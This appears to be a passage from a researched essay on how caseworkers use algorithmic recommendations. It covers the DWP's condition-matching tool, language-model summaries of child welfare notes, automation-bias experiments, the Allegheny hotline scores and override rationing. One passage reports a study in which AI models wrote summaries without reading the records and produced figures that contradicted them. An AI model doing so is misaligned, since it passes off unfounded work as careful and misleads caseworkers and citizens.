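Caseworkers particularly liked the idea of using an algorithm's advice to persuade other people. A recommendation could help convince a manager to pay for a medical report. It could also help convince a jobseeker to accept an internship, because the caseworker could say that most people in the same situation had benefited from one. A jobseeker who had a good reason to refuse might then find it harder to be heard.

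One participant wanted an assistant that would point out, for example, that a citizen had not completed any of their last nine internships. He did not want this advice kept in the archive, because he was the specialist and the decision was his to make with the citizen. He had a point, since a record of nine unfinished internships with no explanation could prejudice the next caseworker. But if nobody keeps the advice, the citizen cannot find out that it influenced the decision, or explain what went wrong with the internships.

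### When the software makes the entry

Agencies also use software to fill in parts of the file and leave caseworkers to correct them. The DWP has done this with claims for Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a British benefit for people whose disability or health condition limits their work. Claimants describe their condition in their own words, and the department must match this to an entry on its list of recognised conditions. Agents did this by hand until July 2020, when software began making the first attempt, according to DWP's official transparency record, *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*.

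The first version compared words by their spelling. It changed chronic fatigue into chronic renal (kidney) failure and matched the partial amputation of a foot to "partially sighted". Only 35 per cent of its matches were correct, and agents had to deal with the rest themselves. The department admits that this frustrated them.

These errors differ from the ones in the Wisconsin assessments because an agent can compare the claimant's own words with the software's match, and usually one of them is plainly wrong. Correcting the error takes attention but little discretion, and nobody needs to invent an entry to get the right result. The department had considered a drop-down menu instead of the free-text box, but rejected it because claimants who could not find their condition might worry that they were not entitled. The free-text box also preserved the evidence agents needed to catch the mistakes.

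Checking is especially important because the software registers the claim under the closest match before an agent reviews the case. The agent's on-screen task list includes checking the code for the health condition, but any mistake the agent overlooks stays in the file. The department says it trains staff not to simply accept the software's result, but acknowledges that both the software and the agent can make mistakes. The 65 per cent figure is the proportion of matches that needed correcting, and agents may have corrected a smaller proportion.

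The department says the tool had processed more than 780,000 cases and saved 42,500 hours of work by early 2025. That is an average of a little over three minutes saved per case across both versions of the tool.

In 2024 the department replaced the spelling comparison with a small language model that converts a phrase into 384 numbers representing its meaning and finds the closest condition on the list. It now matches "chronic fatigue" to "fatigue". In a test on 360 conditions that real claimants entered, 87 per cent of the matches were correct, which leaves about 47 wrong. According to the same record, the monthly average is 91.4 per cent and the department constantly reviews it. Yet the record lists a planned check of live matches as "still outstanding", because the operational side seemed content with the accuracy. Agents who had been correcting about two matches in three might well be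 content to correct one in ten, but their being content does not show that they catch the remaining errors.

The test sample was small partly because of privacy concerns. People may write sensitive things in a free-text box, so the department collected the entries for only a few hours. If it kept each wrong match with the agent's correction, it could measure accuracy continuously, but it would have to store more information about people's health.

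Claimants had no public description of the tool for more than four years. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* reports that the department first published details in February 2025. During that time, a claimant with chronic fatigue would probably not have thought to ask whether the department had registered kidney failure. Shelley Hopkinson of the charity Turn2us told the newspaper that automation could help people who face long waits for decisions, provided they understood how the systems worked and had clear ways to challenge mistakes.

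### Language models that read the whole file

The matching tool handles a few words at a time, while larger language models can process pages of case notes, including explanations that do not fit into a form. They might, for example, find a note about a child's winter illness, which CANS has no place to record. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites design sessions in which caseworkers for homeless people saw value in tools that could summarise case notes.

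Moon and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about staying involved with some families longer than necessary. Its caseworkers write a service plan of goals and activities with each family, then record every meeting, call and message in case notes. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could track a family's progress from these notes. They used Llama 3.1, a small model that runs on a local computer, so the notes did not have to go to an outside company.

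The researchers took 100 closed cases with 6,031 notes. They had the model summarise each note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary indicated that the family was completing or working on a planned activity. One researcher read and labelled all the notes by hand, and consulted two co-authors from the agency about the ambiguous ones.

The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the model and the human labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.60 for cases that lasted up to 145 days, 0.40 for those of 233 to 387 days and 0.47 for the longest group. The longer cases more often involved courts, outside services and children living away from home. The agency particularly wanted to understand the longest cases, but the model was less reliable on these than on the short ones.

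Part of the difficulty may arise because the model answered the question from its own summary, so details it left out could not affect the answer. Moon and colleagues chose this method to handle notes in many different formats, and they let the model write longer summaries for longer notes. A stronger model might well do better, but agencies must keep such notes private, which limits the models they can use.

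Even perfect labels could mislead a manager. In the longest cases, the proportion of notes about planned activities fell in the later stages, even in the researchers' own labels, when new problems arose that the plan did not cover. For instance, a plan might call for better communication between a parent and child, but then the parent might be put under house arrest and be unable to visit. The caseworker could be working hard on the new problem while the notes showed no progress on the old goal. Somebody who knows the family would understand why, but a manager looking at a chart of planned activities might think the case had stalled.

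The test used real case notes, and two practitioners at the agency helped interpret them. It did not measure what caseworkers would do with the model's answers in their own cases.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested language models that can open and create files by themselves. The researchers built four sets of public service records, for a participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways, and ran ten models on them for a total of 2,400 runs. With open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want", the models read the main records in 97 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. When told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs but read the main records in only half.

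A summary by a model that has not read the records would be a serious problem in a case file, because it might look the same as a careful one. Some of the documents the models wrote also contained budget figures or counts that contradicted the records. When told in additional runs to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a real problem in the records 87 per cent of the time, far more often than the other models. It also wrote a document that contradicted the records in 35 per cent of runs.

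These rates do not apply directly to casework. The records were constructed, none of them was a benefit or child welfare file, and the models could not ask anyone a question. Most of the models were small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. Specialists reviewed the scenarios, and seven people with doctorates in information systems rated samples of the results, but no caseworkers used the models on their own cases.

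A caseworker can check the DWP's medical match by comparing two short phrases. Checking a summary for a missing fact is harder because the caseworker has to know what is in the file, which usually means reading it. That takes up much of the time the summary was supposed to save. Links from each statement to the original note would make false statements quicker to find, but they would not help the caseworker find facts the summary leaves out.

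## How caseworkers respond to a recommendation

A caseworker with the power to decide can respond to a software recommendation in four ways. They can accept it, ignore it, combine it with their own judgement, or follow it selectively, taking the advice that fits what they already believe and discounting the rest. An agency that relies on caseworkers to catch the software's errors is counting on them to combine its recommendations with their own judgement.

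### Telling the responses apart

A single decision seldom shows how a caseworker responded to a recommendation. If the software recommends investigating a family and the caseworker opens an investigation, the caseworker may have accepted the advice without thinking, weighed it carefully, or decided before looking at the score. To tell these responses apart, a researcher needs a series of cases, some idea of what the caseworker would have decided without the advice, and ideally a record of which recommendations were wrong.

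| Response | Pattern across many cases | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Decisions follow the recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it | Reaching the same conclusion independently |
| Ignoring | Decisions are the same with or without the advice | Considering the advice each time and seldom finding it persuasive |
| Combining | The advice changes some decisions, and the caseworker rejects wrong advice more often than right advice | Following selectively, if the caseworker's prior beliefs happen to be accurate |
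| Following selectively | The caseworker follows advice more often when it fits a belief or stereotype, even if it is no more accurate | Having good professional reasons to doubt a surprising result |

Accepting a system's recommendation is often sensible, but it becomes automation bias when other evidence should have led the caseworker to a different decision. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of resulting error: errors of commission, where the caseworker acts on a wrong recommendation despite contrary information, and errors of omission, where the caseworker misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Omissions are harder to study because nobody may look at the unflagged case again.

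The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes even when it makes fewer than they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the answer, and aversion in forecasts of behaviour, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. Casework involves both checking facts, such as whether a claimant declared their savings, and forecasting, such as whether a child will come to harm, so findings from a benefits office may not apply to a child protection hotline.

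### When review reduces errors

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision and correct 40 of the errors, but they also change 5 per cent of the 900 right decisions, which makes another 45 wrong. That leaves 60 errors they missed and 45 they introduced, a total of 105, so the review has made the results slightly worse. If the reviewers change only 2 per cent of the right decisions, they introduce 18 errors and the total falls to 78.

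The general formula is:

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e is the proportion of decisions the algorithm gets wrong, c is the proportion of those wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and w is the proportion of correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. The first term gives the errors that reviewers leave uncorrected, and the second gives the errors they introduce.

Review helps only if reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil, or ec > (1 − e)w, where e is the algorithm's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct and w is the share of its right decisions that they spoil. If the algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and reviewers correct 40 of them, they break even if they spoil 40 of the 900 right decisions, or about 4.4 per cent. This break-even rate falls as the algorithm becomes more accurate. If it got only 20 decisions wrong and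 reviewers still corrected 40 per cent of them, they would correct eight and do more harm than good if they spoiled more than eight of the 980 right decisions, or about 0.8 per cent.

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation corrects no errors and adds none, so the error rate stays the same. A reviewer who changes a random tenth of the original 1,000 decisions would on average correct ten errors and spoil 90 right decisions, raising the number of errors from 100 to 180. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a review was careful or negligent.

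The total can also hide selective following. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to two groups of 500 and the algorithm makes 50 mistakes about each group. Reviewers correct 30 of the mistakes about the first group but only ten about the second, because the latter fit a stereotype. They also wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the correct decisions in each group. The total is still 78 errors, but 29 affect the first group and 49 affect the second.

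The formula weights all errors equally, although a needless visit from a social worker and a missed case of abuse plainly differ in seriousness. It also doesn't rank which errors to correct first if the agency limits the number of overrides. The greatest practical difficulty is that somebody has to know which decisions were right.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence (following advice selectively) in the Netherlands. In their first two experiments, 1,509 participants made simulated decisions about school teachers' employment. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

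The comparison with a human expert is important because people may defer to any adviser who seems confident. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the human expert, and did not find that they did. Under this fairly strict definition of automation bias, participants who relied too much on both advisers equally would show no bias, though that would not help a citizen who received a wrong decision.

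The second experiment also tested selective adherence. Participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This suggests that people carry over to algorithms a habit they already had with human advice.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the sample and the timing changed together, so civil servants might have behaved differently from the earlier participants even without a scandal. Researchers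 are still comparing professionals with lay people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, covers automation bias and algorithm aversion at the US Military Academy and among the general public.

### Advice that confirms professional judgement

The beliefs that influence how someone treats advice can be stereotypes, but they can also come from training and experience. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested this with Dutch police officers. In May 2021 they sent an online survey to about 400 officers, of whom 124 completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help seal off the area and chose between two locations on a map. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations.

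The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would choose from experience. Officers said that people who rob cash machines nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars, so a location near the motorway matched their professional judgement. The system recommended this location in some scenarios and the alternative in others, and it gave a reason in just over half of the scenarios. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, which produced 294 sets of answers.

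| Average trust in the recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues estimate that officers' trust in a recommendation was 0.38 of a point lower when it contradicted their professional judgement (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explaining the recommendation had no significant effect on trust. On average, even unexplained recommendations that contradicted officers' experience scored above the midpoint of the trust scale, so the results do not support the paper's conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

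The evidence about what officers did is more indirect. Selten and colleagues showed that officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement and, separately, that officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to choose the recommended location. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of choosing it by about 28 per cent, with a confidence interval from almost nothing to about 62 per cent. They did not report a direct test of whether officers followed matching advice more often. Their original design included a group that received no recommendation, but they left it out because it could not test their hypotheses. That group might have shown how many officers would have chosen the recommended location anyway.

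None of the scenarios had a correct answer, so lower trust in unexpected advice could reflect bias or expertise. An officer who knows how cash machine robbers usually escape has good reason to doubt a system that recommends waiting somewhere else. Selten and colleagues recognise that officers can correct a faulty system when its advice contradicts what they know, but will probably miss its errors when they share its biases. Officers may also reject a fair system whose advice contradicts their own biases.

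The explanations may have failed because they gave officers little new information. The reason given for the motorway location was that robbers often flee by motorway, which officers had themselves told the researchers. A reason containing a new fact, such as a sighting of the car, might have changed more minds. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, propose that the value of an explanation depends on the person, the task and the organisation. Ideally, they say, it helps the user decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. Caseworkers can often cross-check by telephoning a school or asking for a document, instead of choosing between the software and their intuition.

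### What practitioners say they do

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in the United Kingdom and the United States. The study covered three tools. One British tool applied fixed rules to data such as school attendance and flagged particular children. The American tool was a trained model that gave each case a risk score. The third, also a trained model, produced a two-page brief for practitioners at two British sites. In each interview, which lasted about an hour, the practitioner talked through three invented cases.

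Nine of the 13 interviewees combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored it, and only one deferred to it. Two people fell into two categories, so these figures add up to 15. Five interviewees were not yet using their tool in daily work, so they were describing what they expected to do.

The result depends heavily on how Snow classified the answers. Snow counted practitioners as combining if they were willing to reconsider or change a decision because of the tool. One said that a score of 20 on a case they had decided not to pursue would make them look at it again, though perhaps not change their mind. An agency may want exactly this from its staff, but it is easy for practitioners to say they would reconsider a case, whether or not they would in practice.

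Ignoring the tool was also not clearly distinct from cross-checking it. As an example of ignoring the tool, Snow describes a practitioner who would telephone the school about a child's attendance even if the tool showed 100 per cent. In the practitioner's scenario, a colleague had reported a concern that conflicted with the tool's figure, and calling the school was a good way to find out which was right.

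Practitioners who ignored the tools often knew little about them. Some thought the software could not use qualitative information, although both trained models used written case notes. Those who combined the tool's recommendation with their own judgement generally understood the tool better. Training does not seem to explain the difference, because people with the same training on the same tool understood it to very different degrees. Better understanding may lead people to use a tool, or people who find a tool useful may try harder to understand it.

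An agency's response to complaints may strongly affect whether caseworkers use a tool. Two practitioners who used the British fixed-rule tool knew that its data were out of date. One had visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high-risk, and learned that the child had died. This practitioner had complained repeatedly about the data, saw no prospect of change, and ignored the tool. The other took part in a pilot to make the data more current. In the meantime, this practitioner used the flags to choose which children to discuss, and told partner organisations two weeks before the meeting so that they could bring recent information.

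Combining did not guarantee sound judgement, as seven of the nine practitioners in this group also showed signs of bias in the invented cases. One case concerned a boy whom the tool rated as low-risk apart from poor school attendance. Snow told practitioners that a week earlier somebody had closed an almost identical case in which the child was in fact being abused. Several said they would treat the boy's case with more caution. Snow interprets this as recall bias, in which a vivid memory has too much influence, but concedes that some of the caution might be reasonable learning. The caution seems easy to defend, since the two cases were almost identical.

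The practitioner who deferred had said early in the interview that they would not base their decision on whether a child had five flags or none. Snow then described a child with five flags who had not worried the practitioner in previous meetings, and the practitioner said they would investigate immediately. Snow suspects the reason was fear of missing a child at risk rather than faith in the software. Snow also found nobody who would drop a case against their own judgement because the score was low. Ben Green argues that caseworkers can take the blame for a system's errors, so they may have reason to be afraid. That fear could make them better at catching scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

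### Why interviews and experiments may disagree

Most of Snow's interviewees described themselves as open to persuasion, while the Dutch officers trusted advice less when it contradicted them. Both findings could be true of the same people. A practitioner who remembers the tool changing their mind once can truthfully say that they combine its advice with their own judgment, whereas an experiment averages over all the responses, including those in which unexpected advice had little effect.

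People may also find it hard to notice that they follow advice selectively. Advice seems accurate when it matches their own view and mistaken when it doesn't, so they can feel they are judging each recommendation on its merits. One of Snow's interviewees was comfortable with the American tool partly because they could look at a family's history, predict a very high score, and usually be right. Such a person would find the tool reliable even if they had never learned anything from it.

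Interviewees may prefer not to tell a researcher that they do whatever the computer recommends. Invented cases help with this problem, as the practitioner with the five flags showed, but participants in an online experiment decide alone, about people who do not exist, and their mistakes harm nobody. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on software, while having to account for decisions to others reduced it. Such experiments may leave out all of these influences, so it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate how common automation bias is.

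The experiments are also short. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have used highly reliable systems for a long time. An officer who sees three recommendations has no time to become complacent, but a caseworker who has seen 2,000 good ones may have stopped checking them. These studies found little automation bias, but their short length makes that weaker evidence about established systems than about new ones.

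### Faulty scores at a child protection hotline

Records of real decisions avoid some of these problems, and a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has provided unusually useful ones. Its workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each call, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited by Saxena and Guha, found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare.

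Two models produced the Allegheny score. One estimated the probability that the authorities would remove a child from home, and the other the probability that someone would call the hotline about the child again. The developers trained them on the county's referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child on the call. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" screen-in, but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

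After the tool had been running for some time, the county discovered that some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which gave the models incorrect information. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close. When the score shown was wrong, workers were less likely to follow the recommendation, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

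This is good evidence that the workers were not simply accepting the scores. The study also found that their decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it either. The workers could consult the administrative records themselves and knew what the caller had said, so they could suspect an error if they saw a low score beside a long history of previous concerns. A caseworker who sees only a score would be much less likely to notice the problem.

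A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the models would have produced with correct data. The models could also have been wrong about a child even with correct data. The workers' success with faulty data does not show that they could find a flaw in the models themselves. To do that, they would need to know which factors the models used and how much weight each carried.

Workers might also go against a score without thinking it wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that risk is only one factor in hotline decisions. For example, a worker may trust a high score and still screen out the call because a recent investigation already covered the same concern. Agreement with the score is therefore a poor measure of how well workers use the tool.

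### Racial disparities with and without the workers

People can override scores unfairly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of American courts in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in incarceration after the courts adopted risk scoring.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) found the reverse in Allegheny County, where workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced. The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data, and gave them that data. Two days later, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published revised figures for calls where workers could choose whether to investigate, in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

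| Who decided | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers, using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

In the original figures, the gap was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it, so the main finding still holds after the correction. But the first two rows are almost identical. The workers prevented the tool from widening the gap, and the tool did little to narrow the existing gap. This fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' conclusion that introducing the tool did not significantly reduce or increase disparities.

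The workers' decisions show less racial disparity than a rule based on the tool's labels would, but how much less depends on the rule. The percentages in the last row match the proportions of children whom the tool labelled high-risk, so the hypothetical rule there amounts to investigating all of them. A stricter rule could have covered only the children with the "mandatory" label, who made up 32.5 per cent of the Black children and 20.8 per cent of the white children. The gap would then have been 11.7 points, but a Black child would have been about 1.6 times as likely as a white child to face investigation, compared with 1.4 times under the broader rule and 1.2 times under the workers' decisions.

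A smaller gap does not prove that the workers made better decisions. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, compared with 46.5 per cent for workers using it. With the new data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate. The measure is also doubtful because researchers judge the decision to investigate by whether the child is later removed from home, and an investigation can itself lead to removal. Nobody could put reliable values for e, c and w into the formula for this hotline.

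The workers were also trying to predict different outcomes from those the tool predicted. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring workers against the tool's targets to scoring players in a game they are not playing. Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed workers to find out how they used such a tool. Workers relied on case details that the model did not have and on their own beliefs about what it could do, and they felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it. They knew its predictions did not match their own aims, but they had little information about how it calculated a score. They could therefore recognise that a score did not fit a case without being able to say why, which would make it hard to give a family or a supervisor a precise reason for an override.

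The figures on screening decisions end in July 2018 and come from the first version of the tool, so they do not show how workers would respond to a later version or a different model.

### When advice changes the discussion

A more recent field experiment suggests that a tool can help even when workers neither follow its scores closely nor reject them. *Better Together?* (2025) compares child protection workers' decisions with and without an algorithmic tool, which again gave scores from 1 to 20. When the tool was available, workers did not intervene more often for children with high scores, as they would have if they had followed it mechanically. They did not intervene less often for these children either, which counts against algorithm aversion. Yet children suffered less harm when workers had the tool, and racial disparities in screening decisions were smaller.

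The workers' discussions may explain the effect on harm. When the tool was available, they talked more about subjects that complemented the information it used. If a score has already summarised a family's administrative history, the team can spend its time on what the caller saw or who else is looking after the child. The advice would then change what workers ask as well as what they conclude. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the change in discussion may have accompanied the better outcome without causing it.

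The field experiment's result on race differs from Allegheny County's, where the racial gap hardly changed. The Allegheny figures compare one period with another, so other changes at the agency could have hidden an effect of the tool, or the two agencies may have used their tools differently. In the field experiment, a manager who checked only whether interventions rose for high-scoring children would have concluded that the tool made no difference.

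## Which cases receive an override when overrides are limited

A caseworker who notices a wrong recommendation may still decide not to override it. Each override uses up a limited resource, such as an hour for the written justification, a supervisor's goodwill or one of the few places in a better programme. Using it for a moderately strong case on Monday may leave nothing for a much stronger one on Thursday. Even a caseworker who overrides only wrong recommendations therefore has to choose which of them to correct.

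### One override and three cases

Suppose a caseworker has one override and sees three cases, one after another. Overriding the system's result would help each citizen by an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The caseworker learns the amount when the case arrives, has to decide at once, and cannot come back to it later.

Working backwards from the last case gives the best rule. With one case left, the caseworker has no reason to save the override, so they use it and gain 0.5 on average. With two cases left, they should use it on the first only if the benefit exceeds that 0.5. This happens half the time, with an average benefit of 0.75. Otherwise the last case gets the override, with an average benefit of 0.5. Having an override with two cases left therefore brings an average benefit of 0.625, so with three cases left, the caseworker should use it on the first only if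 the benefit exceeds 0.625.

| Cases left, including this one | Benefit needed for an override | Chance that this case gets it, if the override is unused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 15% |

The threshold is lower when more overrides are available. With two overrides and three cases left, it is 0.375, because having a second override for the last two cases would raise their expected benefit by only 0.375.

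Multiplying every benefit by ten raises the thresholds to 5 with two cases left and 6.25 with three, but the chances of an override remain 50 and 37.5 per cent.

### The general model

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work this out for any number of overrides and cases. Their caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period two households compete for one place, for instance in transitional housing, and the default policy gives it to the household that is worse off. An override gives it to the other household. The gain from an override is:

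Δ = max(I_M − I_m, 0)

Here I_m is how much the place would improve life for the household that is worse off, and I_M is the same for the other household. In the model, these improvements are unrelated to need, so half the time the needier household would also benefit more and an override would gain nothing. The example above leaves these cases out. If an override gained nothing in half of all cases and the gains in the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold with two cases left would be 0.25.

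Every worthwhile override in this model takes a place from the needier household. It replaces need with benefit as the principle for allocating places, and many citizens would not call that correcting a mistake.

The caseworker's rule depends on the time and the budget left. Let V(τ, k) be the highest total welfare the caseworker can expect with τ periods and k overrides remaining. The caseworker should override if the gain is positive and:

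Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of having one more override for the remaining periods. Economists use the same kind of rule to model job search, in which a jobseeker accepts an offer only if it is worth more than the expected value of looking further.

The newer result, from Pokharel and colleagues, is that the caseworker's override rate depends only on the shape of the distribution of improvements and on the time and budget left. They write each household's improvement as I = a + sX, where X is a random quantity with a fixed distribution, a adds the same amount to every improvement, and s scales them all. When the caseworker compares two households, a cancels out. The factor s multiplies both the gain and the threshold, so it does not change the chance that a gain clears the threshold.

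Pokharel and colleagues simulated a caseworker with one override to use over two periods. They varied how improvements were distributed across households but kept the average the same. When the improvements were fairly similar, the caseworker used the override in the first period about 32 per cent of the time. When a few households stood to gain far more than the rest, the figure fell to about 20 per cent, because it was worth waiting for one of them. A manager who sees few overrides therefore cannot conclude that little was at stake, since the caseworker may be saving them for rare emergencies.

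The result also assumes that the only drawback of using an override is losing the chance to use it later, which fits a quota better than it fits paperwork. Suppose instead that one case remains and an override is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds 0.2, because writing a justification takes effort. If benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an override is worthwhile 80 per cent of the time. If the benefits are ten times larger and the paperwork stays the same, it is worthwhile 98 per cent of the time. The size of the benefits therefore matters when effort discourages overrides.

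### The same claim at a different time

Whether someone gets an override can depend on things their own file would not show, such as how many cases are left and whether the caseworker has already used the override. If two people would each gain 0.6, the one who arrives with two cases left gets it because the threshold is 0.5, while the one who arrives with three left does not because the threshold is then 0.625. Someone who comes last could get an unused override for a benefit of 0.01, while someone who would gain 0.99 gets nothing if the override has already been used.

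The rule has a good defence, since no other rule produces more total benefit when cases arrive one at a time. In the example with three cases, its expected benefit is 0.695. An agency that wanted more equal treatment could apply one threshold to all three cases. The best such threshold, about 0.46, lowers the expected benefit to 0.659, a loss of about 5 per cent. That loss may be acceptable, but a single threshold removes only part of the unfairness, because later cases still cannot receive the override once it has been used.

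Holding all three cases until the end and choosing the strongest would raise the expected benefit to 0.75, and the order of arrival would no longer matter. But people would have to wait, which might be acceptable in a dispute about a backdated payment but not for a family with nowhere to sleep tonight.

### What the St. Louis records show

Pokharel and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of rationing in the records of households that entered the homelessness system in St. Louis, Missouri, between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed some households in emergency shelter and others in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more intensive help. St. Louis had no scoring formula at the time, so caseworkers had no software recommendations to override and no override quota.

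The researchers therefore had to reconstruct a default. They fitted short decision trees, using up to four yes-or-no questions per household, to predict placements from 34 facts about each household. One tree predicts transitional housing for households headed by a man with a monthly income of $666.50 or less, provided he had called the homelessness hotline before or was under 23. The researchers counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override, and caseworkers overrode 21.3 per cent of predictions. In an upgrade, the tree predicted shelter and the caseworker chose transitional housing. A downgrade was the reverse.

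Some of these overrides are presumably mistakes by the tree, but Pokharel and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many. Others may follow a more complicated routine that four questions cannot capture. A much more flexible model predicted placements far better, although its predictions still differed from caseworkers' decisions in 18.8 per cent of cases.

The table gives odds ratios with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A ratio above 1 means more overrides than in the comparison period, and an interval that includes 1 means the direction is uncertain. The last two rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in departures over the previous seven days, which is roughly six more departures from shelters or four more from transitional housing.

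| Condition | All overrides | Upgrades | Downgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, compared with Tuesday to Friday | 1.24 (1.07–1.44) | 1.14 (0.92–1.42) | 1.24 (1.01–1.53) |
| Weekend, compared with Tuesday to Friday | 0.76 (0.60–0.96) | 0.81 (0.57–1.15) | 0.64 (0.46–0.88) |
| December, compared with October | 0.59 (0.43–0.82) | 0.73 (0.45–1.19) | 0.55 (0.34–0.87) |
| More departures from shelters | 0.97 (0.90–1.04) | 0.84 (0.76–0.94) | 1.16 (1.04–1.29) |
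| More departures from transitional housing | 0.98 (0.91–1.05) | 1.10 (0.99–1.22) | 0.81 (0.72–0.90) |

If caseworkers overrode 20 per cent of predictions from Tuesday to Friday, these ratios would imply about 24 per cent on Mondays and 16 per cent at weekends. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that work builds up by Monday and that services can take in few people at weekends.

Only downgrades clearly increased on Mondays, though the two estimates are close enough that upgrades may have increased too. A downgrade leaves a place in transitional housing free, which Pokharel and colleagues describe as saving the budget. More downgrades on Mondays are therefore not evidence that caseworkers use up their overrides early in the week.

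Overrides were also more common in October, the first month of the federal fiscal year, than in November, December or June. The other eight months did not differ clearly from October. Caseworkers gradually using up a yearly allowance would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because overrides would still be common in November and December and would be rarest in September. Pokharel and colleagues found no evidence that the link between free places and overrides grew stronger over the year. They conclude that they cannot use their data to distinguish the rationing of overrides from other explanations tied to the calendar.

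Recent workload seems to have mattered less than the calendar. The number of households that caseworkers had placed in the previous seven days had no clear relationship with upgrades or downgrades. This measure is crude because it counts placements but not the hours or staff available to make them.

The evidence on free places is stronger. Caseworkers were less likely to downgrade a household when more people had recently left transitional housing, and more likely to do so when more had left the shelters. So a household's chance of transitional housing could depend on how many other people had moved out that week. When the researchers instead counted departures in the previous calendar week, the relationship with downgrades was no longer clear, but more departures from shelters were still associated with fewer upgrades.

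The records show that departures from a reconstructed routine varied with the calendar and with free places. They do not show that caseworkers had a limited number of overrides. Following a recommendation for transitional housing also uses up a place, so any service with too few places might show a similar pattern. The fixed number of overrides, the deadline and the caseworker's knowledge of each benefit all come from the model. The records also do not test the result about the shape of the distribution.

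### Whether caseworkers can judge the benefit

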